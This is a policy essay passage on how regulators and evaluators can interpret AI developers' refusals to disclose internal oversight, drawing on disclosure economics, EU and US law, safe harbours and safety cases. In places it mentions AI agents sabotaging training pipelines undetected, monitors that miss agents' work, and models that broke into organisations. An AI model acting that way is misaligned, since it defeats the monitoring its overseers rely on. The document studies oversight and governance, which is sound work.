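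A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and some countries are late in passing them. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted such a law, while ten other countries had published drafts. The directive doesn't let countries set stricter or more lenient rules except where it says so, but the drafts still differ in ways that could matter to companies. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Matheson reported that Ireland hadn't published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would be on time. Delays matter because a claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts in a late country can interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but that may not be enough to create a new presumption.

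Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day points out that a substantial modification or update could bring one under the new rules. AI developers update their products often, so the date a model first went on sale may not determine which rules apply.

### A rule about the company's conduct

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care. The defendant could have tried to disprove this, and the claimant would still have had to prove the rest of the case.

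A duty of care concerns how a company behaves, including how it monitors its systems, so the presumption would have been at least a provisional finding about the kind of conduct a scorecard is meant to grade. It wouldn't have covered most internal deployment, because an agent that edits a company's own training code isn't normally a high-risk system under EU law. The proposal never became law. According to Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, the Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 amid worries about overregulation.

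### Drugs from a factory that refuses inspection

US drug law penalizes obstructing an inspection, whatever the inspection would have found. Under section 501(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2012, a drug is adulterated if it was made or stored at a site whose owner, operator or agent delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. It's illegal to sell adulterated drugs across state lines, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop them at the border.

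Suppose a factory makes pure tablets but won't let inspectors see its laboratory. From then on, the law treats its tablets as adulterated, even if a chemical analysis proves they are pure. The company could argue only that it hadn't really refused or limited the inspection. FDA guidance accepts reasonable explanations for some delays. For example, a factory that makes a drug for only a few weeks a year might ask the inspectors to come during those weeks.

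The FDA can't find every fault by testing tablets, since a later batch may be bad, so it relies on checking how a factory works. The law treats a drug as adulterated if the factory doesn't follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets. If inspectors can't see the factory, they can't vouch for anything it makes. The same reasoning applies to AI models, because a few days of tests can't show how a company reviews its code.

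The FDA's rule on refused inspections is easy to apply because the agency doesn't have to estimate how many honest factories refuse them. However, the rule can deprive patients of a good medicine, and the FDA has at times used its discretion to let in medicines from restricted factories to prevent shortages. An AI regulator might face similar pressure if hospitals or government departments depended on a model whose developer refused an inspection.

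The word "adulterated" could also mislead people who don't know the legal definition, since it suggests that someone found a fault in the drug. An AI regulator that borrowed the rule could instead call a model "not cleared for use" because the developer had refused an inspection. That would have the same effect without implying that the regulator had found a fault.

A ban on sales would do little about internal deployment, because a developer can keep using a model it isn't allowed to sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds this weakness in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. Under the bill, regulators could ask for a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but the enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system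 to outsiders. To cover the training pipeline, a rule like the one for drugs would have to restrict what a company may do with its own models on its own computers, a much more intrusive power.

### What the EU can demand from AI developers

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check whether a company is complying. Its request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines, so a developer can't claim that the request was unclear.

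If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company deliberately or negligently ignores a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or denies access for an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, and it sent requests for information that month.

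The ban on incomplete answers is useful because it applies even to true statements. If the Commission asked what share of pipeline changes human experts review, it could fine a developer that truthfully replied only that all changes go through review. But the fine wouldn't reveal the share, and nothing in these articles lets the Commission presume that it is low.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict or withdraw a model where that is necessary and appropriate. It does not list a refusal to answer as a ground for either request. The Commission might argue that withdrawal was necessary because it couldn't evaluate the model, but it would have to make that case, whereas the FDA needs only to show that the factory refused.

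The developer might also dispute whether the Act covers the question. Kwon and Casper note that the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, yet defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use. A company could describe an agent that edits its training code as part of its research. The EU's code of practice narrows this gap, because companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life. The Commission could reasonably argue that it needs to know about human review to check that companies are keeping this commitment.

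Even a company that cooperates may have little to give regulators. Kwon and Casper find that the EU requires detailed assessments of a model's capabilities only when a company releases it. For models used internally, high-level policy documents are enough. A company must reassess a model when its capabilities change significantly, but the company decides what counts as significant.

### Reports and audits in US state law

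California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to send summaries of internal-use risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer doesn't send a required report or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

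These penalties may not reach a developer that says nothing about human review. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report the share of changes that people review, so California can hardly fine a company for omitting it. A lawyer might even advise a developer to leave the figure out, since an incorrect one could count as a misleading statement. SB 53 protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, which ought to reassure an honest developer, but a developer may still think it safer not to report the figure.

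Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, before New York's amendments, that both laws have further gaps. Some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, and neither law defines the word. The states receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them independently. New York requires developers to register, so it will know whom to ask, but registration won't show which internal models they have. California has no register, though its law protects some employees who report problems.

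Kwon and Casper call the difficulty circular, because regulators need information to exercise oversight and oversight to get information. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. A regulator that receives only summaries may not know enough to ask the questions a developer would refuse to answer. Trade officials have a similar problem, but competitors show them where to look by filing petitions. An AI regulator would have to rely on employees, incident reports and outside assessors for leads.

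Illinois' SB 315 adds audits to reporting. This could help with verification, since an auditor can compare a company's reports with its records. If the company withholds some records and the auditor reports the gap, as financial auditors report a scope limitation, the state learns which claims nobody has checked. The state learns much less if the auditor only confirms that an audit took place.

The table compares what each law does about a refusal.

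| Law | What sets it off | Main consequence | What the law lets the authority conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| US anti-dumping law | A company doesn't answer to the best of its ability | Usually a higher duty | A dumping margin, for setting the duty |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defendant disobeys a disclosure order | It has to disprove the defect | That the product was defective, unless disproved |
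| US drug law | A factory limits or refuses an inspection | It can't legally sell the drug | That the drug is legally adulterated, whatever its quality |
| EU AI Act | A provider ignores a request or denies access | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Nothing about safety |
| California's SB 53 | A developer doesn't send a required report | A penalty of up to $1 million | Nothing about safety |
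| New York's RAISE Act | A developer doesn't send a required report | A penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Nothing about safety |

Officials can still use their judgement under the AI laws. The Commission might respond to a refusal by evaluating the model, and a court hearing a penalty case could draw the ordinary inferences from missing evidence. But neither the EU nor the two states have told officials to treat an undisclosed safeguard as absent, or to stop a company from relying on it until somebody has checked it. This caution has some merit for a regulator new to the subject, because a fine can't mislead the public about how safe a model is, but it also lets a developer pay the fine and continue as before.

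### When a company answers in private

OpenAI gave evidence to an Australian inquiry in October 2026 and provided some information in private. Providing information privately is not a refusal to answer the inquiry. If its members received a full answer to a question, they have no reason to hold OpenAI's public silence on that question against the company. The answer may have shown them that OpenAI's practices are good or that they are poor.

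People outside the inquiry know only that OpenAI was willing to share the information with investigators who could act on it. That makes it a little less likely that the company was hiding something alarming, but how much less depends on what the investigators asked and whether they could check the answers. An answer as vague as "all changes go through review" would be no more useful in private than in public.

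An inquiry can tell the public more without publishing the confidential material. It could list the questions that OpenAI answered in private and any that the company declined to answer, and state whether the private evidence changed the inquiry's conclusions. METR's redaction statement for its four-company report served a similar purpose. Without such an account, a scorecard's publisher should record that OpenAI answered the inquiry privately and leave the scorecard's own question about human review marked "not disclosed". The publisher could also put the same question to OpenAI directly. The company couldn't easily claim that answering would take too long, because it had already prepared an answer for the inquiry.

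## Does holding silence against developers make them disclose more?

Evaluators and regulators who penalise silence hope, among other things, that companies will answer next time. Economists have a more optimistic theory, in which all but the worst firms disclose even without a penalty, because buyers read silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981, and economists call the predicted chain of disclosures unravelling.

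### The unravelling argument

Suppose five firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it to buyers for free. Buyers know the range of qualities but can't tell silent firms apart, so they pay each one a price equal to the average quality of the silent firms.

If nobody discloses, every firm gets 3. The best firm can get 5 by proving its quality, so it does. The average quality of the silent firms then drops to 2.5, which gives the firm with quality 4 a reason to disclose, and so on.

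| Firms still silent | Price of a silent firm's product | What the best silent firm gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The worst firm gains nothing by disclosing, but silence doesn't help it either, because buyers know that any better firm would have disclosed. Since well-run firms never refuse to disclose, a refusal is conclusive evidence that a firm is not well run.

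The argument holds only if disclosure is free, buyers can verify it, and everyone knows that the firm has the information. Buyers must also notice the silence and work out what it means. If any of these assumptions fails, some firms can do better by staying silent.

### Costs and ignorance

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia examined what happens when disclosure costs a firm something, for instance because competitors learn from it. Suppose that disclosing costs each of the five firms 1.2. The firms with qualities 5 and 4 still disclose, because doing so raises their prices by 2 and 1.5. The firm with quality 3 would raise its price by only 1, so it stays silent along with the two worst firms, and all three get a price of 2. The silent firms are still worse on average, but a buyer who assumed that each of them was the worst firm would be wrong about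 two of the three.

That mistaken assumption would produce more disclosure, though. If buyers treated every silent firm as a 1, as a no-credit rule does, the firm with quality 3 would disclose, since it would keep 1.8 after costs instead of getting 1. The firm with quality 2 would keep only 0.8 by disclosing, so it would stay silent and buyers would underrate it. An evaluator can therefore get more disclosure by treating silence more harshly than the evidence justifies, but its ratings of the firms that stay silent will be less accurate. US trade officials accept a similar trade-off when they add a deterrent to an exporter's estimated margin.

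In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, considered firms that may have nothing to disclose. His point can be shown with ten firms, two at each quality from 1 to 5, where only one firm in each pair has measured its quality. The five that haven't must stay silent, and their average quality is 3. A firm that knows its quality is 1 or 2 can stay silent too, and buyers can't tell it from those five. The seven silent firms then have an average quality of 18/7, or about 2.6, so the firm with a 2 does better by staying silent than by disclosing it. The firms that haven't measured their quality get less than the 3 buyers would pay if they knew those firms were merely ignorant.

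If nine firms in ten had measured their quality, buyers would pay a silent firm only about 1.7, and only firms with a quality of 1 would stay silent. An evaluator can therefore put pressure on silent developers by finding out who has the information. It can help to ask "do you record how many pipeline changes people review?" before asking what share of changes they review, provided that the developer answers the easier question truthfully.

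### Audiences that don't take silence as bad news

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory where disclosure was free and everyone knew that the sender had the information. An earlier working paper, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), describes the design. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the players at random, made one the sender, and showed the sender a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number, to the nearest half. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses, whatever the true number.

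In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should report it, and receivers should take silence to mean a 1. Under the payoff formula that Jin and colleagues give, however, a sender could do better by staying silent if receivers weren't suspicious enough. A sender with a 2 earned about 17 units by reporting it to a receiver who then guessed 2. By staying silent, the same sender lost about 29 units if the receiver guessed 1, but earned about 38 if the receiver guessed 2.5.

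Receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. Most consistently guessed above 1 when the sender was silent, and many guessed far above the average of the numbers that senders withheld. Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected, and found that senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, so those who withheld were mostly exploiting receivers' real tendency to guess too high.

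This didn't go away over 45 rounds, even though most players had played both roles within the first few. The experimenters gave them no feedback, because buyers in real markets often get none. Someone who buys salad dressing, for example, may never find out how unhealthy it was. When the experimenters revealed the true number after each round, receivers' guesses improved. Telling receivers the average of the numbers that senders had disclosed made no difference. In the 2015 version of the paper, telling them how often senders disclosed each number helped, but a 2018 revision didn't find this. An AI evaluator couldn't easily publish such rates, because it would have to know how good the silent developers' oversight is.

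Participants in this experiment could earn at most about $25 over its 45 rounds. Film studios make the same decision with much more money at stake. They sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, and these films tend to be below average (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012). If audiences reasoned as the theory predicts, they would avoid such films. However, *To Review or Not to Review?*, the 2012 paper, compared 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10–30% more domestic box-office revenue. Fans tended to be disappointed by these films, which suggests that they had expected something better.

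Studios choose which films to withhold from critics, so some of the extra revenue may come from differences between the films, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, which covered 856 films, found no gain in foreign markets or DVD sales. That fits the explanation that audiences were fooled, since by the time of those releases people could read reviews or ask their friends. It also found that studios withheld only 7% of films. If withholding was so profitable, they should have done it more often, so they may have overestimated how readily audiences would infer that a withheld film was bad.

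Silence can also come from the best firms. The American Economic Association describes a study of Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to publish their hygiene grades. Many of those with the top grade, A+, did not. Economists have suggested that a very good firm may stay silent to distinguish itself from middling firms that are eager to prove themselves. A well-regarded AI developer might likewise feel no need to answer a questionnaire, although it would be hard to tell whether arrogance was the reason instead.

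### Compulsory hygiene grades

Governments can require disclosure instead of relying on buyers to be suspicious of silence. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. The fall in admissions became a standard argument for compulsory disclosure.

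The finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning is now in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with better hospital data and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. Admissions fell afterwards even in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. Inspection scores did rise, but inspectors may have become more generous to restaurants that were a point or two short of an A.

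Mine safety offers somewhat better evidence that disclosure changes conduct. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that injuries at US mines fell after mine owners had to include safety records in their financial filings. The records were already public elsewhere, so the change seems to have come from showing them to investors. An evaluator who wants developers to respond might do more by getting existing information to people with influence over them than by asking for new details.

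Inspectors already visited restaurants and mines and counted the same things at each, but nobody does this for human review of training pipelines. A law that required developers to publish the share of pipeline changes that a human expert reviews would first have to define "change", "review" and "human expert".

### Do the assumptions hold for AI developers?

For questions about oversight, they mostly don't. Answering can be costly, and the developer may never have measured what the evaluator wants to know.

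The biggest problem is that outsiders can't verify most of the answers. In the five-firm example, the best firm sets itself apart by proving its quality. If it could only claim a 5, the firm with a 2 could claim the same, and buyers would discount both claims. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* that AI companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework". Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments of AI developers still rely on public information, which rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

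A developer with excellent human review therefore gains less from publishing its figure than the theory predicts. It could gain more by letting an assessor count the reviews and confirm the figure. Unravelling should also go further for things outsiders can check themselves, such as whether a company has published a safety framework.

The effect also depends on who holds silence against a developer. If its customers don't ask for safety information, a developer has little reason to publish it quickly. In 2025, according to Transformer, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without ever publishing a system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests). For weeks, outsiders didn't know whether Google had tested its model at all, and anyone who concluded from the silence that it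 hadn't would have been wrong.

Unravelling also assumes that everyone agrees on which answers are good. An evaluator may find a 90% rate of human review reassuring, while an investor may see it as a sign that the company is slow to automate. A developer with a low rate could boast about it to investors and refuse to disclose it to evaluators.

A firm may also withhold good news today because disclosing it would make silence harder to explain later, when the news is bad, according to one theory in the disclosure literature that Jin and colleagues summarise. This could be a strong motive for AI developers, because their models do more of the work every year, so the share of changes that people review will probably fall. A developer that reported a 70% review rate this year would invite questions if it published no figure next year.

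### What companies disclosed before AI incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* tests how well one system of compulsory disclosure covers the harm AI does. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be held liable for misleading statements.

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed AI systems involved in at least one incident. Two AI models sorted the incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, and a human coder who checked samples of 100 agreed closely with the main model. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed both before and after, the researchers then checked whether the company's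 filings had mentioned that type of risk.

| | Mentioned in the next filing | Not mentioned in the next filing |
|---|---|---|
| **Mentioned before the incident** | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| **Not mentioned before the incident** | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In half of the cases, the company never mentioned the type of risk. Disclosure depended greatly on who was hurt. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes, errors and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, 29% of the harms to society matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 1% in the real data. The gap therefore isn't just due to companies mentioning some risks more often. They conclude that companies tend to disclose a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay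 for it.

An incident by itself seldom prompts a company to say more. Among the 1,049 incidents involving a type of risk the company hadn't yet mentioned, only 9% led to a mention by the next filing. Where the company had already mentioned the risk, it usually left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents.

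Yet overall disclosure has grown. The share of incidents whose risk type went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Many companies began to mention AI risks at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release, and new European rules arrived in the same period, so the study can't show which of these caused the change.

A company that didn't mention a risk wasn't necessarily withholding something, because the risk may not have mattered to a reasonable investor. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't filing with the SEC. It covers harms from AI systems, not oversight inside the company. It supports the idea that developers disclose what they can be held accountable for, but it doesn't test whether bad marks for silence would have the same effect as lawsuits and fines.

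### How pressure can backfire

A company under pressure to disclose can respond with statements that commit it to nothing. The count in *Whose Risks Count?* is generous to such statements, since almost half of the valid matches it checked rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Under similar pressure, cybersecurity warnings to investors became more common but less informative. Companies that gave these warnings used to be more likely to suffer breaches later, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include them whether or not they were especially exposed.

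A developer can also hide information by disclosing it in a complicated form. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin ran an experiment in which senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and mostly profited from doing so. Receivers understood why a sender might do this but overestimated their own ability to interpret the reports. Similarly, a developer required to disclose its review figures could publish 40 pages of them, split by team and tool, and few readers would work out the share that matters. Evaluators can limit this by specifying the number they want and giving no credit for an answer that omits it.

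Pressure to disclose can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. Suppose a regulator orders developers to publish the results of any test of their reviewers, but doesn't require a test. A developer that suspects its reviewers miss a lot will avoid testing them, and can then say truthfully that it doesn't know. An evaluator who readily excuses ignorance makes this worse. It would be better to grade separately whether the developer has run the test, so that not knowing lowers its grade.

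Companies can leave a voluntary assessment. If a bad report hurts a developer more than no report, the developers with the worst oversight have the most reason to stay away, and so do honest ones that expect to be misjudged. Fewer companies wrote their own reports for the Transparency Index in 2025, though nobody has shown that its scoring was the reason. METR conceded to this risk by letting companies leave its pilot quietly.

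The last danger is that a company that admits a fault fares worse than one that says nothing. Journalists can write a better story about an admitted fault than about an unanswered email. US securities law can also favor silence. In Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), but can sue over a half-truth. A company that says a little therefore takes a risk under that rule that a silent company avoids, although other rules can still require companies to disclose.

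A scorecard's publisher can make sure that a company never scores better by staying silent than by admitting the worst fault, but it can't control how newspapers and customers react to an admission. When it describes a fault that one company admitted, it can at least also name the companies there that wouldn't answer the same question.

### Safe harbours and other remedies

A safe harbour protects people from a penalty if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, available only to auditors who follow established best practices. These would protect outsiders who look for faults, but a developer needs a different kind of protection if it is to promptly report faults it finds in its own oversight.

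Suppose a developer discovers that its monitors have missed a whole category of agents' work. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find out and fine it $10 million. Its expected fine for staying silent is $2 million, so if it cares only about money, it will report the fault only if the fine for reporting is lower. A fine of $1.9 million would be enough, and would leave the developer with almost as much reason to avoid such faults, because its expected cost would hardly change. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this argument for self-reporting in 1994.

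The discount has to be much larger if faults are hard to find. At a 2% chance of discovery, the developer would report a fault only if the fine for a reported fault were below $200,000, which would barely deter anyone. A safe harbour therefore works best alongside inspections. A regulator also can't waive the loss of customers, which may worry a developer more than any fine.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has run a scheme of this kind since the 1990s. A company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It must report before the agency would probably have found the violation itself. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and it excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

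An AI regulator could copy most of these conditions. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents it had found by reviewing its own evaluation runs. The rule should encourage disclosures like this, although the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into should keep any right to compensation. The report would have to be specific, or developers would get immunity for a vague sentence about gaps in monitoring. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on AI developers. California protects reasonable statements made in good faith, but this protection covers mistakes in what a company says, not the faults it admits.

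Verification and a more demanding audience would address the causes of silence more directly. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments make audits a condition of buying AI systems, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defence, and specify that frontier developers need explicit insurance for AI risks. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A government department that won't buy without an audit would notice silence, and an auditor with access to the records would let a developer with good oversight prove it. But most of the human review in a training pipeline happens long before anyone buys the model, so a purchasing rule would reach that review only if the audit covered the company's internal deployment as well as the product.

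## What should an evaluator conclude from a refusal?

An evaluator who counts a refusal against a developer should be able to give an argument that the developer can check and dispute. Suppose the evaluator has asked what share of its internal agents' activity the developer monitors. The argument for an adverse inference would go like this:

1. The developer has the information.
2. The question was precise, and the developer could have answered it with reasonable effort.
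3. The evaluator offered a confidential way to answer.
4. Under those conditions, a developer with favourable facts would usually have answered.
5. This developer didn't answer.
6. The evaluator should therefore lower its estimate of how much the developer monitors.

The argument doesn't establish how far the estimate should fall after a refusal, or that the developer monitors nothing. A refusal is weaker evidence if the question was unclear or the developer had no confidential way to answer it.

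### Checking the premises

A large developer probably keeps records of what its agents do. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to keeping central logs that reveal concerning behaviour. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

A developer's logs may not show what share of sessions it monitors, because a monitoring system records only the sessions it covers. To know how many sessions the system missed, the developer needs a separate count of all sessions, perhaps from its computing records. A developer that looks only at the system's logs may sincerely believe that the system covers everything. The evaluator should therefore ask whether the developer has a count of all sessions before treating its silence as withholding.

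Outsiders can struggle to ask a precise question because they don't know what the records contain. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes this problem in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, a lawsuit over MiDAS, an automated system that Michigan's unemployment agency used. The plaintiffs wanted documents showing how the system's decision rules worked, who had changed them and why. The contractors replied that these were trade secrets, and the agency cited a state confidentiality law. The court held that the party controlling the data has the main responsibility for proposing whose files to search and which search terms to use, and that this party can't use its superior knowledge of the data to obstruct a good-faith request.

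An evaluator can't require a developer to suggest a better measure, but can invite it to. If the developer thinks "activity" is too vague and offers to count sessions instead, that improves the question. If it calls the question vague without suggesting an alternative, it has a poor excuse for refusing.

An offer of confidentiality counts only if a sensible company could accept it, which takes more than a promise to be discreet. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems.

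The claim that a developer with good monitoring would usually have answered is the hardest to support, because nobody knows how often such developers refuse. OpenAI's public statements are consistent with this claim. In August 2026 the company described its earlier monitoring only roughly, without percentages. It then extended its monitoring, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described it as covering all internal deployments that use tools. The company became more exact once it had better monitoring to report. But this is one company, under unusual pressure after an incident, so its example doesn't show how most well-run developers behave.

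### Objections

A developer doesn't owe a private evaluator an answer, so the evaluator shouldn't penalize it for refusing. The evaluator can still draw an inference from the refusal, just as a hiring manager may wonder why a job applicant won't give a reference from her last employer. The developer's freedom to refuse does affect how much to infer. If a company receives 40 questionnaires a year and answers only regulators, its refusal mostly reflects that policy.

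Small companies may have nobody to answer questionnaires. Charnock and colleagues propose a report on internal deployment every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's use of its models changes significantly. A company with 30 employees could find that a heavy burden. An evaluator should compare such a company with others of its size, ask it only the most important questions and accept rough answers. But if the company runs thousands of agents and can't spare an hour to estimate how many it monitors, it may also lack the staff to monitor them.

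A developer might also refuse because it expects the evaluator to use any answer against it. Suppose a group that campaigns to shut down AI companies asks for the monitoring figure. A developer that monitors 95% of its agents' work could reasonably expect the group to publicize the other 5%. If good and bad developers both refuse for this reason, the refusal is hardly evidence of which kind a developer is. The evaluator can reduce the developer's risk by letting it choose a neutral reviewer and by agreeing in advance on what to publish. Because a developer can also use claims of bias as an excuse, the evaluator can check whether it answers evaluators who have praised it.

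A refusal to discuss one item is usually weak evidence about the others. A developer that won't discuss its monitoring may still protect its models from theft very well. An evaluator should therefore draw conclusions only about the refused item, unless something connects it to another. For example, learning that the developer has no central record of its agents would be a reason to doubt both its monitoring and its ability to investigate an accident.

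### Should the developer have to prove that it is safe?

Some people would say that the evaluator doesn't need to infer anything from a refusal, because anyone who imposes a risk on others has to show that the risk is under control. The operator of a nuclear power station, for example, has to show that the station is safe enough before it can open, and regulators don't have to prove that it is dangerous to stop it. The operator chose to create the risk, profits from it and knows the most about it, while the neighbours may have had no say. Much the same is true of a developer whose agents can edit the code that trains its next model. If the developer won't say how much it monitors those agents, it hasn't shown that it controls them, and the evaluator can conclude this without guessing how often honest developers refuse.

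This view is persuasive when someone has to decide whether to permit something. It is less useful for estimating the chance of an accident, because "unproved" isn't a probability. It also depends on somebody having the power to withhold permission. A scorecard's publisher can write that a developer hasn't shown its oversight to be effective, but can't stop the developer from running its agents.

Companies in dangerous industries often meet this burden with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case has a main claim, narrower claims that together support it, and evidence for each narrower claim. Engineers are supposed to start it when they start designing the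 system and keep it current until the system is retired.

AI developers have only begun to use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treated full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. The Indian Express pointed out that these guidelines cover only that stage of training, not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

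### How a gap counts in a safety case

Suppose a developer claims that its agents can't seriously damage the training pipeline without anyone noticing. It might support this with three narrower claims: live monitors cover every agent that can edit the pipeline, the monitors catch most sabotage, and staff respond to alerts before the damage spreads. The developer then refuses to show how many agents the monitors cover.

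*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies an existing method for handling doubts about a safety case. If reviewers can neither confirm nor dismiss a doubt, they treat the claim it affects as "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, including the developer's main claim. They treat a claim as false only if they confirm a doubt that directly contradicts it. If a refusal leaves a doubt unresolved, the developer's main claim is therefore unsupported, much as an auditor who can't get the evidence declines to give an opinion but doesn't call the accounts wrong.

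The developer can still strengthen its case without revealing its monitoring coverage. It could, for example, show that the unmonitored agents run on isolated computers and can't reach the pipeline, which would make monitoring them much less important. The method also lets a decision-maker accept a minor doubt after explicitly assessing the risk. One missing day of logs might be minor enough, but a refusal to show any coverage figures wouldn't be.

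Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case in which every part had to hold. If the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. If an evaluator has only 50% confidence in the claim about coverage, confidence in the main claim can't be above 50%, however good the evidence for the other claims is. A separate argument that doesn't rely on monitoring could raise confidence in the main claim.

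These numbers are less exact than they look. Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely various doubts were to prove correct by using a panel of 50 simulated experts, all instances of the same language model. They found that producing numbers was useful for improving a safety case, but that credible numbers were hard to get.

The developer also writes its own safety case and wants it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness is acceptable because a prosecutor argues the other side. They want outsiders to search for weaknesses as a prosecutor would, and mention an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. A developer that withholds details from outside reviewers leaves its one-sided case without that check.

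### Safe systems and good paperwork

A strict burden of proof will sometimes block a safe system. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes clearing an AI system for a particular use only if six conditions hold. These include monitoring after release, a named responsible organisation, a way for people to appeal, and a plan for withdrawing the system. Doing very well on the other conditions doesn't make up for failing a required one.

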